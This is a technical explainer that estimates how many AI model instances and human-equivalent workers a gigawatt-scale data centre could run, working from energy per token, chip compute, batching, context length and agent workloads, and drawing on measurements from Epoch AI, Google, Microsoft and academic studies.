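# Energy per token and the number of AI workers that could run at once

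## The basic calculation: power, energy per token and tokens per worker

A language model is a computer program that reads and writes text, and it uses electricity for every piece of text it handles. Models run on chips in data centres, which have limited power. Dividing a data centre's power by the energy used per piece of text gives the amount of text it can produce each second. Dividing that amount by the text one copy of the model produces each second gives the number of copies that could work there at once. That number affects how much research AI could do, including research on AI itself, and how many people would be needed to oversee the work.

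### Units and terms

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Some models also generate reasoning that the user never sees. OpenAI counts those hidden tokens as output, and generating them uses electricity too.

A model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model does its job well. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, called the active parameters. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and trends, uses the open model Kimi K2.6 as its example. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, of which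 32 billion are active for any one token.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the usual rule is 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, or 64 billion FLOP per token for Kimi K2.6. This slightly undercounts the total, because the model also does work to relate each token to the text before it, and that work grows with the length of the text. Some sources count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* converts to two FLOP.

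Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* lists the H100 at about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Dividing by eight gives roughly 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

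That is the "dense" rate. Spec sheets often show a figure twice as high, which holds only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. Using the higher figure by mistake doubles any count based on it.

Energy is measured in joules, and a watt is one joule per second. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion joules per second, about the power that the largest AI sites use. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules. At 3 joules per token, a 1,000-token answer uses 3,000 joules, or a little over 0.8 watt-hours.

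### Counting by energy

A running instance is one stream of work by a model at a given moment: one conversation or one program being written. Let P be the power available for inference, in watts; e the energy per token, in joules, for the whole data centre; and r the number of tokens per second that one instance produces. Then:

**running instances = P / (e × r)**

P divided by e is the number of tokens the site can produce each second. Dividing that by r gives the number of instances it can run at once. Equivalently, e times r is the power that one instance draws, and dividing P by that power gives the same number.

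At 3 joules per token, a 1 GW site produces about 333 million tokens per second. If each instance generates 100 tokens per second, it draws 300 watts, and the site can run about 3.3 million instances at once. The inputs are round numbers for illustration.

"Copies" is a loose word for these instances, because many can share a set of weights. Epoch AI models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that holds one set of Kimi K2.6's weights, which takes up about 500 gigabytes. In the basic version of Epoch AI's model, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the rack's output keeps rising until it serves around 870 requests at once.

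The speed of 100 tokens per second is fairly high for a public service. Epoch AI measured about 30 to 60 tokens per second for several leading models in spot checks in spring 2026. At 35 tokens per second, if the energy per token, e, stayed the same, the same gigawatt would support 9.5 million instances at 105 watts each. In practice, serving each user faster usually raises e.

P and e also have to cover the same equipment. A data centre uses power for cooling and loses some in its electrical systems, as well as running computers. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power divided by the power its computers use. *Position* (2026), which treats inference as a process for turning energy into tokens, gives an industry average PUE of about 1.56 and 1.08 to 1.09 for leading sites. If the 3 joules had been measured at the servers, the full energy per token at an average site would be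 4.7 joules, and the number of workers would fall from 3.3 million to 2.1 million. At a leading site it would still be about 3.1 million.

Outsiders can rarely measure e for a commercial service, so they estimate it. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of such services, multiplies the chips' rated power by the fraction of it in use and by the PUE, then divides by tokens per second. A chip rated at 1,000 watts, running at 70% of that in a building with a PUE of 1.2, accounts for 840 watts in all. If it produces 280 tokens per second across all its users, each token takes 3 joules. *Token Arena* uses 70% by default when the provider discloses nothing, and it deliberately errs towards higher energy where the data are uncertain.

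Any single value of e is an average over requests with different prompt and output lengths. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) splits a request's energy into the part spent processing the prompt and the part spent generating the output, and shows that the average energy per output token can fall while the request's total energy rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a prompt takes 300 joules and writing each token takes 1. An answer of 100 tokens then uses 400 joules, or 4 per output token. An answer of 1,000 tokens uses 1,300 joules, or 1.3 per output token. A model that gave needlessly long answers would therefore look about three times as efficient on this measure. So a value of e applies to a particular kind of work, and using a value from short chats for long programming sessions can make the estimated number of workers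 quite inaccurate.

### Counting by computing power

The same count can start from chips:

**running instances = (peak FLOP/s × utilisation) / (FLOP per token × r)**

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak rate that goes into useful work. It is low in inference because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, particularly while a model generates its output one token at a time. Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% when it estimated the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.

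Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW of power. Its peak is 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the whole site ran a model with 200 billion active parameters, which is within the range of 50 to 300 billion that Epoch AI guessed for GPT-5, each token would take 400 billion FLOP. At 10% utilisation, the site would produce 350 million tokens per second, enough for 3.5 million instances at 100 tokens per second each.

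This result is close to the 3.3 million from the energy calculation, but only because the model size and utilisation were chosen to make the two match. Changing utilisation from 10% to 5% gives 1.75 million instances, and raising it to 30% gives 10.5 million. Keeping it at 10% but using a model as small as Kimi K2.6 gives about 22 million.

A site needs both chips and power, so the lower of the two counts is the one that holds. *Position* puts this into one equation:

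**tokens per second = min(effective FLOP/s ÷ FLOP per token, watts at the computers ÷ joules per token) × fraction of capacity in use**

"Effective" means after losses inside the chips. Joules per token covers only the computers, and PUE relates their power to the building's. The last term accounts for queues, uneven arrival of requests and spare capacity held for busy hours. *Position* gives an observed range of 0.3 to 0.7 for this term, which would reduce 3.3 million possible instances to between 1 million and 2.3 million busy ones.

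Whether power or chips are the tighter limit can depend on whether the analyst uses the chips' realised speed or their peak speed. In the New Carlisle example, 1.1 GW at 3 joules per token for the whole site allows 367 million tokens per second. The chips allow 350 million at their realised speed, so they are the slightly tighter limit. At their peak speed, they would seem to allow 3.5 billion, almost ten times what the power allows, and power would look like the bottleneck. *Position* recommends the realised speed for this reason, which seems right because the chips never reach their peak speed in practice.

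The energy form is more reliable than the compute form if someone has measured e on the actual work. A measured e accounts for the time that chips spend waiting for memory or for one another. The compute form accounts for this only through the utilisation figure, which shifts as hardware changes. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference (long jobs in which a model works through many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who held utilisation fixed over that year would have underestimated the growth in capacity by a factor of about 1.8. The compute form is still useful when nobody has published an energy figure but the chips and the rough size of the model are known, and it's the natural choice for models that don't exist yet.

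### Running instances and human-equivalent workers

Three million running instances are not three million workers. An instance may write much faster than a person thinks, and it doesn't go home after eight hours. It may also burn through far more tokens than a person would need for the same job. To compare output with people, analysts use another count:

**human-equivalent workers = tokens per day / tokens that match one workday**

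A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's eight-hour day, on tasks the AI can do at all. The number of tokens this takes is very uncertain. Epoch AI used one figure of 240,000, based on an estimate of how fast people think, and another of 800,000 to 8 million, based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person a known amount of time.

The illustrative gigawatt produces 28.8 trillion tokens per day. In the table, power and energy per token are fixed, while the speed of an instance and the number of tokens in a workday vary.

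| Tokens per second, one instance | Tokens that match a workday | Running instances | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240,000 | 3.3 million | 120 million |
| 50 | 240,000 | 6.7 million | 120 million |
| 100 | 8 million | 3.3 million | 3.6 million |
| 50 | 8 million | 6.7 million | 3.6 million |

Halving the speed doubles the number of instances but does not change the number of workers, because the site still produces the same number of tokens. Changing the workday changes the number of workers but not the number of instances. The second row has 18 workers per instance, while the last row has nearly two instances per worker. So a claim that a data centre could hold "millions of AI workers" means little unless it is clear whether it counts workers or instances.

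Both counts also depend on whether they include input tokens, output tokens or both. Models read far more tokens than they write, and reported totals often combine the two. Google has reported serving 1.2 billion tokens per second, which Epoch AI thinks very likely includes input. If its models read eight tokens for every one they write, only about 130 million of those are output. Dividing the full 1.2 billion by a per-worker figure that counts only output would overstate the number of workers ninefold.

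For research, human-equivalent workers are the more natural measure because they track the total amount of work. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000. Even the lowest figure in the table is hundreds of times larger, though the comparison applies only to the parts of research that the models can do. The measure also leaves out speed, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote. At 100 tokens per second, an instance gets through a 240,000-token workday in 40 minutes and an 8-million-token workday in about 22 hours. When each step of a project depends on the one before, adding workers doesn't make the sequence go faster.

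For oversight, the number of running instances is the number of streams that someone might have to inspect or stop at a given moment. The work of reading their output depends on the total number of tokens. The 240,000-token workday assumes a pace of 380 words per minute. At that pace, reading everything generated with the gigawatt would take 120 million people working eight-hour shifts. Reading one token in a thousand would take 120,000 people.

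## How much energy a token takes, and why figures differ

The examples above used 3 joules per token as a round number. Published measurements range from about 0.1 joules to more than 20. Model size explains only part of that range, since the figure near the top is for a model with only 7 billion parameters. The figure depends much more on how many requests a chip serves at once, how long the texts are and how much of the data centre the measurement covers.

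### How a model handles a request

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, it produces the output tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

To relate a new token to the earlier text, the model uses two kinds of intermediate result, called keys and values, for every earlier token. It computes them once and stores them in the chip's memory, in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes, and each request needs its own.

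At each decode step, the chip reads the model's active weights and the request's KV cache from memory, does the arithmetic and produces one token. Moving the data can take far more energy than the arithmetic. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures for the H100 of 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from memory. At those rates, reading a 16-bit weight takes about 187 picojoules, while the two operations that use it take about 1 picojoule in total.

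Take a model with 32 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token, which engineers call a dense model. Reading its weights once takes about 6 joules, and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.03. (Vartziotis and colleagues count six operations per parameter instead of the usual two. That would raise the arithmetic to 0.1 joules, which is still small.)

Batching reduces the energy per token because a chip that serves many requests together reads the weights once per step and uses them to produce one token for every request. With 512 requests, each token's share of the 6 joules falls to about 0.012 joules. Prefill saves energy in the same way even with a single prompt, since all the prompt's tokens share one reading of the weights.

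Batching also spreads out static power, which is the power a chip draws whenever it is on, whatever it is doing. It doesn't help with the KV cache, because each request has a different one. Roughly, then:

**energy per output token ≈ (W + S) / B + K + A**

W is the energy to read the weights once, S is the static energy used during one decode step, and B is the batch size. K is the energy to read one request's KV cache, and A is the energy of the arithmetic for one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, W grows with B because different requests use different parts of the model.

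With a small batch, few tokens share W and S. A long context raises K and also limits B, because a longer cache takes up more memory. A chip with no requests still uses static energy but produces no tokens.

In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much more energy a model uses to write a token than to read one. They ran programming agents on an Nvidia B200, the generation after the H100, and recorded the energy and token counts of each model call. For a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, they estimated 6.4 millijoules per new input token and 660 per output token, about a hundred times as much.

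The gap is probably smaller in a busy commercial service. In the same study, a dense model with 27 billion parameters used 3.5 joules per output token. Reading its 8-bit weights once would take about 2.5 joules at the H100's rate, so the chip was probably serving one request, or very few, at a time.

Decode also leaves much of the chip unused. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* gives measurements for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. When the model read four 2,048-token prompts and wrote one token for each, the chip was active 98% of the time and drew 559 watts. When it wrote 128 tokens for each, the chip was active 57% of the time and drew 273 watts. Decode still used most of the energy in long answers because it took so long. With 16 requests and 512 output tokens each, generating the tokens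 after the first used about 91% of the energy.

### Measurements on the chip

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 2026) has the broadest set of measurements. It covers 46 models on seven tasks, in 1,858 configurations of H100 and B200 chips. For language models, it takes the energy the chips used while the server had a full and steady load and divides it by the number of output tokens, so the result includes the energy spent on reading prompts.

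One of the models, Qwen 3 32B, can answer directly or reason at length first, which allows a comparison on the same B200 chip.

| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Average output tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
| Joules per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Joules per token, largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 |

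Each reasoning token took twice as much energy as a conversation token when both tasks ran at their largest batch. Part of the difference comes from reading longer KV caches, which raised the energy per token from 0.209 to 0.312 joules at the same batch size. The rest comes from memory limits on batch size. The model's weights take about 64 of the B200's 180 gigabytes, which leaves at most 116 for the caches. That is about 0.9 gigabytes per request in a batch of 128, but only 0.23 in a batch of 512, which is too little for long reasoning.

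Averaged over all the models, a reasoning answer used 4,625 joules, 25 times the 184 joules a chat answer used. Reasoning answers were about ten times as long, and each of their tokens used about two and a half times the energy.

Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5, but the saving levels off once the chip is fully busy. Qwen 3 Coder 30B came close to that point at a batch size of around 512 requests, but the much larger DeepSeek R1 filled the memory of eight B200s before reaching it. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for each token.

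*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reports energy savings of up to 87% with batches of up to eight on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Sharing all the energy equally among eight requests would save 87.5%, so nearly all the energy used in small batches is shared.

Batching requests saves less energy per token when contexts are long. *Characterization* measured a 1-billion-parameter Llama model writing ten tokens per request. Going from one request at a time to 16 cut the energy per token 6.3-fold with 512-token prompts, but only 1.17-fold with 4,096-token prompts. Very long answers also raise the energy per token. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 0.34 joules per token for 128-token answers and 1.6 joules per token for 8,192-token answers.

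The size of this effect depends on the model's form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. When Chkir and colleagues raised the context from 128 to 1,800 tokens, decode energy rose by 17 to 18% in two models with the original form of attention and by 3 to 4% in two with more efficient forms. The models were small and the contexts were short. Today's agents often work with more than 100,000 tokens of context, so neither percentage is a good guide to their energy use.

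A mixture-of-experts design also saves energy, though less than the number of active parameters suggests. Chung and colleagues found that the dense Qwen 3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, about a tenth as many. Total size still matters because all the weights have to fit in memory. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the dense 32B model because it needed more chips.

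With few users, a mixture-of-experts model can use more energy per token than a dense one. *Characterization* measured 22.5 joules per token for OLMoE, which has 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, when it served a single short request. A dense Llama model with 1 billion parameters used 2.4 joules. With 16 requests, the figures fell to 1.8 and 0.39 joules. The tests used standard research software not tuned for commercial service and answers of only ten tokens, so the absolute values are probably much higher than a commercial provider's.

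The effect of number format on energy use also depends on batch size. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip has to read but adds conversion steps. Chung and colleagues compared the two formats across models and tasks. In batches of 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, with a median increase of 30%. In batches of 65 to 256, they used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median saving of 11%.

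Adding a chip can also save energy if memory limited the batch size. A single H100 running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B could serve only 64 requests at once. Two H100s could serve 2,048, and their minimum energy per token was 68% lower. A single B200 already had enough memory for large batches, so a second one only added overhead.

### From the chip to the data centre

The figures so far cover only the AI chips. Energy also goes to the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans, to cooling the building, and to the spare machines that operators keep running. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, warns in its glossary entry *Energy per token* that figures from chip sensors and from a site's full power budget are "not interchangeable".

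Niu, Zhang and colleagues, in *TokenPowerBench*, found that the AI chips typically account for more than 60% of a server's energy. For the chips' share of a whole data centre's power, Chung and colleagues cite 50 to 70%, while Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts it at less than half. Converting an energy figure for the chips to one for the whole data centre therefore means multiplying it by between 1.4 and a little over 2.

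Google has published the best-documented company figure. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They measured power at the servers' power supplies and included the smaller models that classify and route prompts. The total has four parts:

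| Part of the system | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 |

The total is about 1.7 times the energy of the working AI chips. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only those chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 watt-hours, which they suggest is closer to what a typical benchmark would measure. Neither figure includes training, networks outside the data centre or the user's device.

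Google calculated this "median" in an unusual way. It ranked its models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt in this ranking, and reported that model's average. It chose this method because a small number of prompts, such as very long ones, use a disproportionate amount of energy. The method is reasonable for describing a typical user's prompt. The mean over all prompts would be more useful for counting AI workers, because a data centre's power has to cover the energy-intensive prompts too, but the paper does not give it.

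Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog). Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman did not explain how OpenAI arrived at the number or which equipment it covers.

Microsoft researchers took a different approach and estimated the energy from public data. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, use this equation:

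**watt-hours per query = (PUE / 3.6) × (server power × output tokens / tokens per second) × (1 / α)**

Server power is in kilowatts, and tokens per second is the server's total output for all users. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The last term, α, accounts for future efficiency gains and equals 1 in the baseline. The equation leaves out input tokens because output uses most of the energy in ordinary chats. The researchers assume 500 input tokens per query, which affect the result only by changing the server's speed.

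The researchers used ranges for most of their inputs. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and they centred the range for its actual draw on 70% of that. PUE mostly lies between 1.05 and 1.40. The speeds come from Nvidia's tests of fully loaded servers. The researchers sampled 10,000 random combinations of these inputs for each of several open models, then pooled the results for the three models with more than 200 billion parameters.

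For ordinary queries, with a median of 300 output tokens, the median result was 0.31 watt-hours per query, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60. For long reasoning queries, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the median result was 3.91 watt-hours. For example, with a PUE of 1.2 and a server that draws 7.14 kilowatts and produces about 2,300 tokens per second, the equation gives 0.31 watt-hours for a 300-token answer.

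Multiplying watt-hours by 3,600 and dividing by the number of output tokens gives joules per output token. Google and OpenAI have not said how long their typical answers are, so the table uses an assumed length of 300 tokens for both.

| Figure | What it covers | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B, conversation | AI chip | 0.15 |
| Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | AI chip | 0.31 |
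| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini | Data centre | 2.9, if 300 tokens |
| Altman, ChatGPT | Unknown | 4.1, if 300 tokens |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary query | Data centre | 3.7 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long query | Data centre | 2.8 |

The last four rows agree fairly well, at roughly 3 to 4 joules per token. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Google and OpenAI figures depend on a guess about the length of a typical answer. If that length were 500 tokens, Google's figure would be 1.7 joules and OpenAI's would be 2.4.

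Dividing median energy by median length is also only approximate, because the query with the median energy need not be the one with the median length. The result can differ a lot from total energy divided by total tokens, which is the figure needed to estimate the number of workers. In Microsoft's estimates, for example, Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, more than twice their median.

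Part of the difference is a factor of 1.31 that they add for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. The rest comes from long answers, which pull the mean above the median. Answer lengths are drawn from an exponential distribution, whose mean is 1.44 times its median, so the mean answer is about 430 tokens long. This gives about 6 joules per output token rather than 3.7.

Newer hardware can use much less energy. In the Michigan study, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model used as little as about 0.4 joules per token when reasoning on four B200s. Multiplying by Google's ratio of 1.7 gives about 0.7 joules per token for the whole data centre. A gigawatt would produce about 170 million tokens per second at 6 joules each and 1.4 billion at 0.7. This range reflects differences in models, chips and operating conditions as well as uncertainty. The 0.7-joule figure assumes large batches and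 full load, which few operators can maintain all day.

### Why older estimates were higher

In a widely cited 2023 estimate, the researcher Alex de Vries put a ChatGPT query at about 3 watt-hours, roughly ten times the figures from Google, Altman and Microsoft. Oviedo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batching. They conclude that estimates that leave out batching and other standard serving techniques are 4 to 20 times too high.

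A rough calculation shows how an unbatched model could use about 3 watt-hours per answer. Suppose a dense model with 175 billion parameters, the size de Vries assumed, served one user at a time. Reading its 16-bit weights once would take about 33 joules at the H100's rate. A 300-token answer would need 300 readings, which would take 9,800 joules, or 2.7 watt-hours. This is nearly the same as de Vries's figure, though the calculation isn't his.

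Some direct measurements have the same problem. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, serves one request at a time so that it can compare models on equal terms. It measured 1.72 watt-hours per query for Llama 3.1 70B, which Oviedo and colleagues adjust to about 1.0 for 8-bit weights. Tests with realistic batching came to 0.04 or 0.05 watt-hours on the same basis. The benchmark is useful for ranking models, but its absolute figures are a poor guide to energy use in a service with millions of users.

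Companies have published little about energy use since 2025. Around mid-2026, the consultancy Brainpool AI found in *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference* that only Google had released a documented figure per prompt, and that Anthropic had released none. It found no official figures for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2. The figures for Gemini and ChatGPT therefore describe those services as they were in mid-2025.

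A more recent outside estimate, made by Ostrovsky in July 2026, puts a free chatbot's response to a 100-word message at about 0.6 watt-hours. The figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it doesn't imply that answering a query now takes more energy than before.

### Objections to joules per token

Operators like joules per token because it lets them compare models, chips and sites in one unit that they can convert into money or carbon emissions. Uptime Intelligence, which advises data-centre operators, acknowledges this appeal in *The problem with energy per token* (2026), but objects in its *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) that the number depends heavily on how operators run their equipment. Published benchmarks often reflect tuned systems under heavy load, while a company running its own servers may have uneven demand and long idle periods.

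Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server is busy 20% of the time and draws a third as much power when idle as when busy. For each unit of energy it uses while busy, it uses another 1.3 while idle, so its true energy per token is 2.3 times what a benchmark would show. At Google, by contrast, idle machines added only about 10% to the energy of the working ones.

PUE does not measure this waste, because the electricity an idle server uses counts as useful load. Computer Architecture Today, a research blog, notes that PUE even improves when computers use more electricity to deliver the same service.

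Uptime's objection is a good reason to distrust a single universal figure, but analysts can still use energy per token to count AI workers if they include idle time exactly once. The tokens-per-second equation from *Position* in the previous section accounts for idle time by multiplying by the fraction of capacity in use. Applying that fraction to a figure like Google's, which already includes idle machines, counts idle time twice.

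*Characterization* raises a different objection, that a longer answer can look more efficient per token while using more energy in total. The previous section illustrated this with invented numbers, but the effect has also been measured. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model served a batch of 16 requests with 4,096-token prompts, lengthening each answer from 10 tokens to 512 cut the energy per output token from 7.46 joules to 0.72 but raised the energy for the whole batch from 1,190 joules to 5,930. If the extra tokens added nothing useful, the longer answers used about five times as much energy for the same result.

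A model's wordiness matters less when estimating the energy a human-equivalent worker uses than when comparing models. The energy for one workday's output is the energy per token multiplied by the tokens in the workday. A wordy model uses less energy per token but more tokens per workday, so the total is still right, but only if both numbers come from the same kind of task.

### What changes when agents do the work

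AI workers would mostly be agents, which use tokens very differently from chatbots. An agent works in turns, calling a tool, such as a program that searches files, and then sending the result back to the model. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* describes how the input at each turn contains all the earlier input and output as well as the new material. The server usually still has the KV cache for the earlier part, so it processes only the new material. The earlier tokens still count as input, though, and engineers call them cached input tokens.

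SemiAnalysis has collected records of real programming sessions for a benchmark called AgentX. vLLM (2026), an open software project for serving models, reports that the median session has 43 turns. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and more than 96% of the input comes from the cache. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that agents now account for most commercial inference traffic.

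The Microsoft figures do not cover this kind of work well. Oviedo and colleagues assume prompts of 500 tokens and warn that prompts of around 100,000 would use substantially more energy, although caching reduces the effect. An agent also makes many requests. Willison relays a heavy user's January 2026 estimate that a day of work with the programming agent Claude Code uses as much energy as about 4,400 typical chatbot queries. At 0.3 watt-hours per query, that is about 1.3 kilowatt-hours.

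Cached tokens take little energy, but not zero. For the Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters, Cho and colleagues estimated 0.54 millijoules per cached input token, about a twelfth of the figure for a new one. As a result, the total number of tokens is a poor guide to the energy of a job. They compared a single programming agent with HyperAgent, a system in which several agents divide up the work:

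| Average per task | Single agent | HyperAgent |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 2.81 million | 2.47 million |
| Output tokens | 16,800 | 48,500 |
| Energy | 10.3 kilojoules | 25.6 kilojoules |
| Energy per token, all tokens | 3.7 millijoules | 10.4 millijoules |
| Energy per output token | 0.61 joules | 0.53 joules |

HyperAgent used fewer total tokens than the other system but two and a half times the energy, because it generated almost three times as many output tokens. Energy per output token was similar for the two systems, so output tokens are a better basis than total tokens for estimating the energy of this kind of work.

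At the rates Cho and colleagues measured, a request with 142,000 input tokens, 96% of them cached, and 444 output tokens would use about 400 joules: 290 for output, 74 for cached input and 37 for new input. But their chip was probably serving very few requests at once, and output might take a smaller share of the energy in a busier service. The Michigan results imply only about 0.09 joules per output token for a similar model in large batches. If the input rates stayed the same, output would then use 40 joules out of 150, and input would use the rest. A commercial service probably falls between these cases, because contexts this long take up memory and keep batches small.

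Headline speeds for agents are especially easy to misread for the same reason. vLLM reports 83,000 tokens per second per chip for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB300 chips, counting input, output and cached tokens together. The benchmark's equipment has more than 1,000 chips and uses roughly 2 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. That implies only 0.024 joules per token.

If output makes up about 0.3% of tokens, as in the median request, each chip writes around 260 tokens per second and uses nearly 8 joules per output token. The share could easily be off by a factor of two, since it again comes from dividing medians, but the gap between 0.024 and 8 joules is far larger. At 0.024 joules per token, a gigawatt would appear to produce more than 40 billion tokens per second. Dividing that by a workday measured in output tokens would overstate the number of human-equivalent workers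 about 300-fold.

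## How fast chips are becoming more energy-efficient

Newer chips are one way to get more tokens from a fixed supply of power, but estimates of how much they help vary widely. Some forecasters expect efficiency to rise by about 20% a year, while Nvidia advertises a 50-fold gain between two of its recent generations. Nvidia's figure is for tokens per watt, rather than the arithmetic per watt used in the forecasts, and comes from large models that its older chips run poorly.

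Those generations are Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin, the newest. The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, and Nvidia sells them in racks of 72 AI chips under the name NVL72.

### What changes from one generation to the next

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off, and smaller transistors take less energy to switch. The B200 gained little efficiency from smaller transistors, because Nvidia makes it with the same class of manufacturing process as the H100. AI 2027 notes that the B200 does 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 but uses twice the area of silicon. Rubin is made with a finer process, which has smaller transistors.

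Lower precision allows simpler multiplying circuits, in addition to the saving in data movement seen with large batches. Hopper chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers, and Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit ones.

More memory beside the processor leaves room for more requests. Quilici and colleagues compared B200 and B300 servers on long programming sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 chips have 50% more memory, and their server handled 384 sessions at once, compared with 196 for the B200 server. The B300 server found 91% of the input in the chips' own memory, while the B200 server found 73% and had to fetch more from the server's slower ordinary memory.

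Faster links between chips reduce wasted energy when a model is too large for one chip. The chips that share the model exchange intermediate results many times for each token, and they waste static power while waiting for one another. According to Epoch AI, the H100's NVLink connection has seven times the bandwidth of PCI Express, the standard connection inside computers. In an NVL72 rack, NVLink joins all 72 chips.

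### Arithmetic per watt and bandwidth per watt

Published trends usually track arithmetic per watt, but decode depends more on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second.

An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 3.6 trillion bytes per second from memory, which is roughly 280 operations per byte read. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each request uses it for two operations, so a batch needs about 280 requests before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. With fewer requests, memory bandwidth limits the speed. With long contexts, the chip must also read large KV caches, so bandwidth remains the limit even in larger batches.

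Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches. In Kimi K2.6, each token uses about one weight in 31, so by the same rule a batch would need nearly 9,000 requests to keep the arithmetic units busy. Arithmetic usually limits prefill, but Epoch AI describes memory bandwidth as a frequent bottleneck for inference as a whole.

AI 2027's figures for arithmetic, bandwidth and data-centre power allow a comparison of the two kinds of efficiency:

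| Chip | Power per chip | 16-bit arithmetic per watt (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth per watt (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 W | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 1,000 W | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| B200 | 1,700 W | 1.47 | 1.31 |
| Rubin (projected) | 3,300 W | 1.81 | 1.6 |

The H200 has the same arithmetic per watt as the H100, but its faster memory can improve decode. The B200 has almost 50% more arithmetic per watt than the H200 but no more bandwidth per watt, so an operator who moved from H200s to B200s with the same number format and batch size might save very little energy on decode. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit weights would help more, because it halves the bytes to read. The Rubin row is rough because AI 2027 made the projection in April 2025, before it had incorporated Nvidia's detailed plans, and lists bandwidth and power for slightly different versions of the chip.

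### The long-run trend

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page with entries up to September 2026, still gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year.

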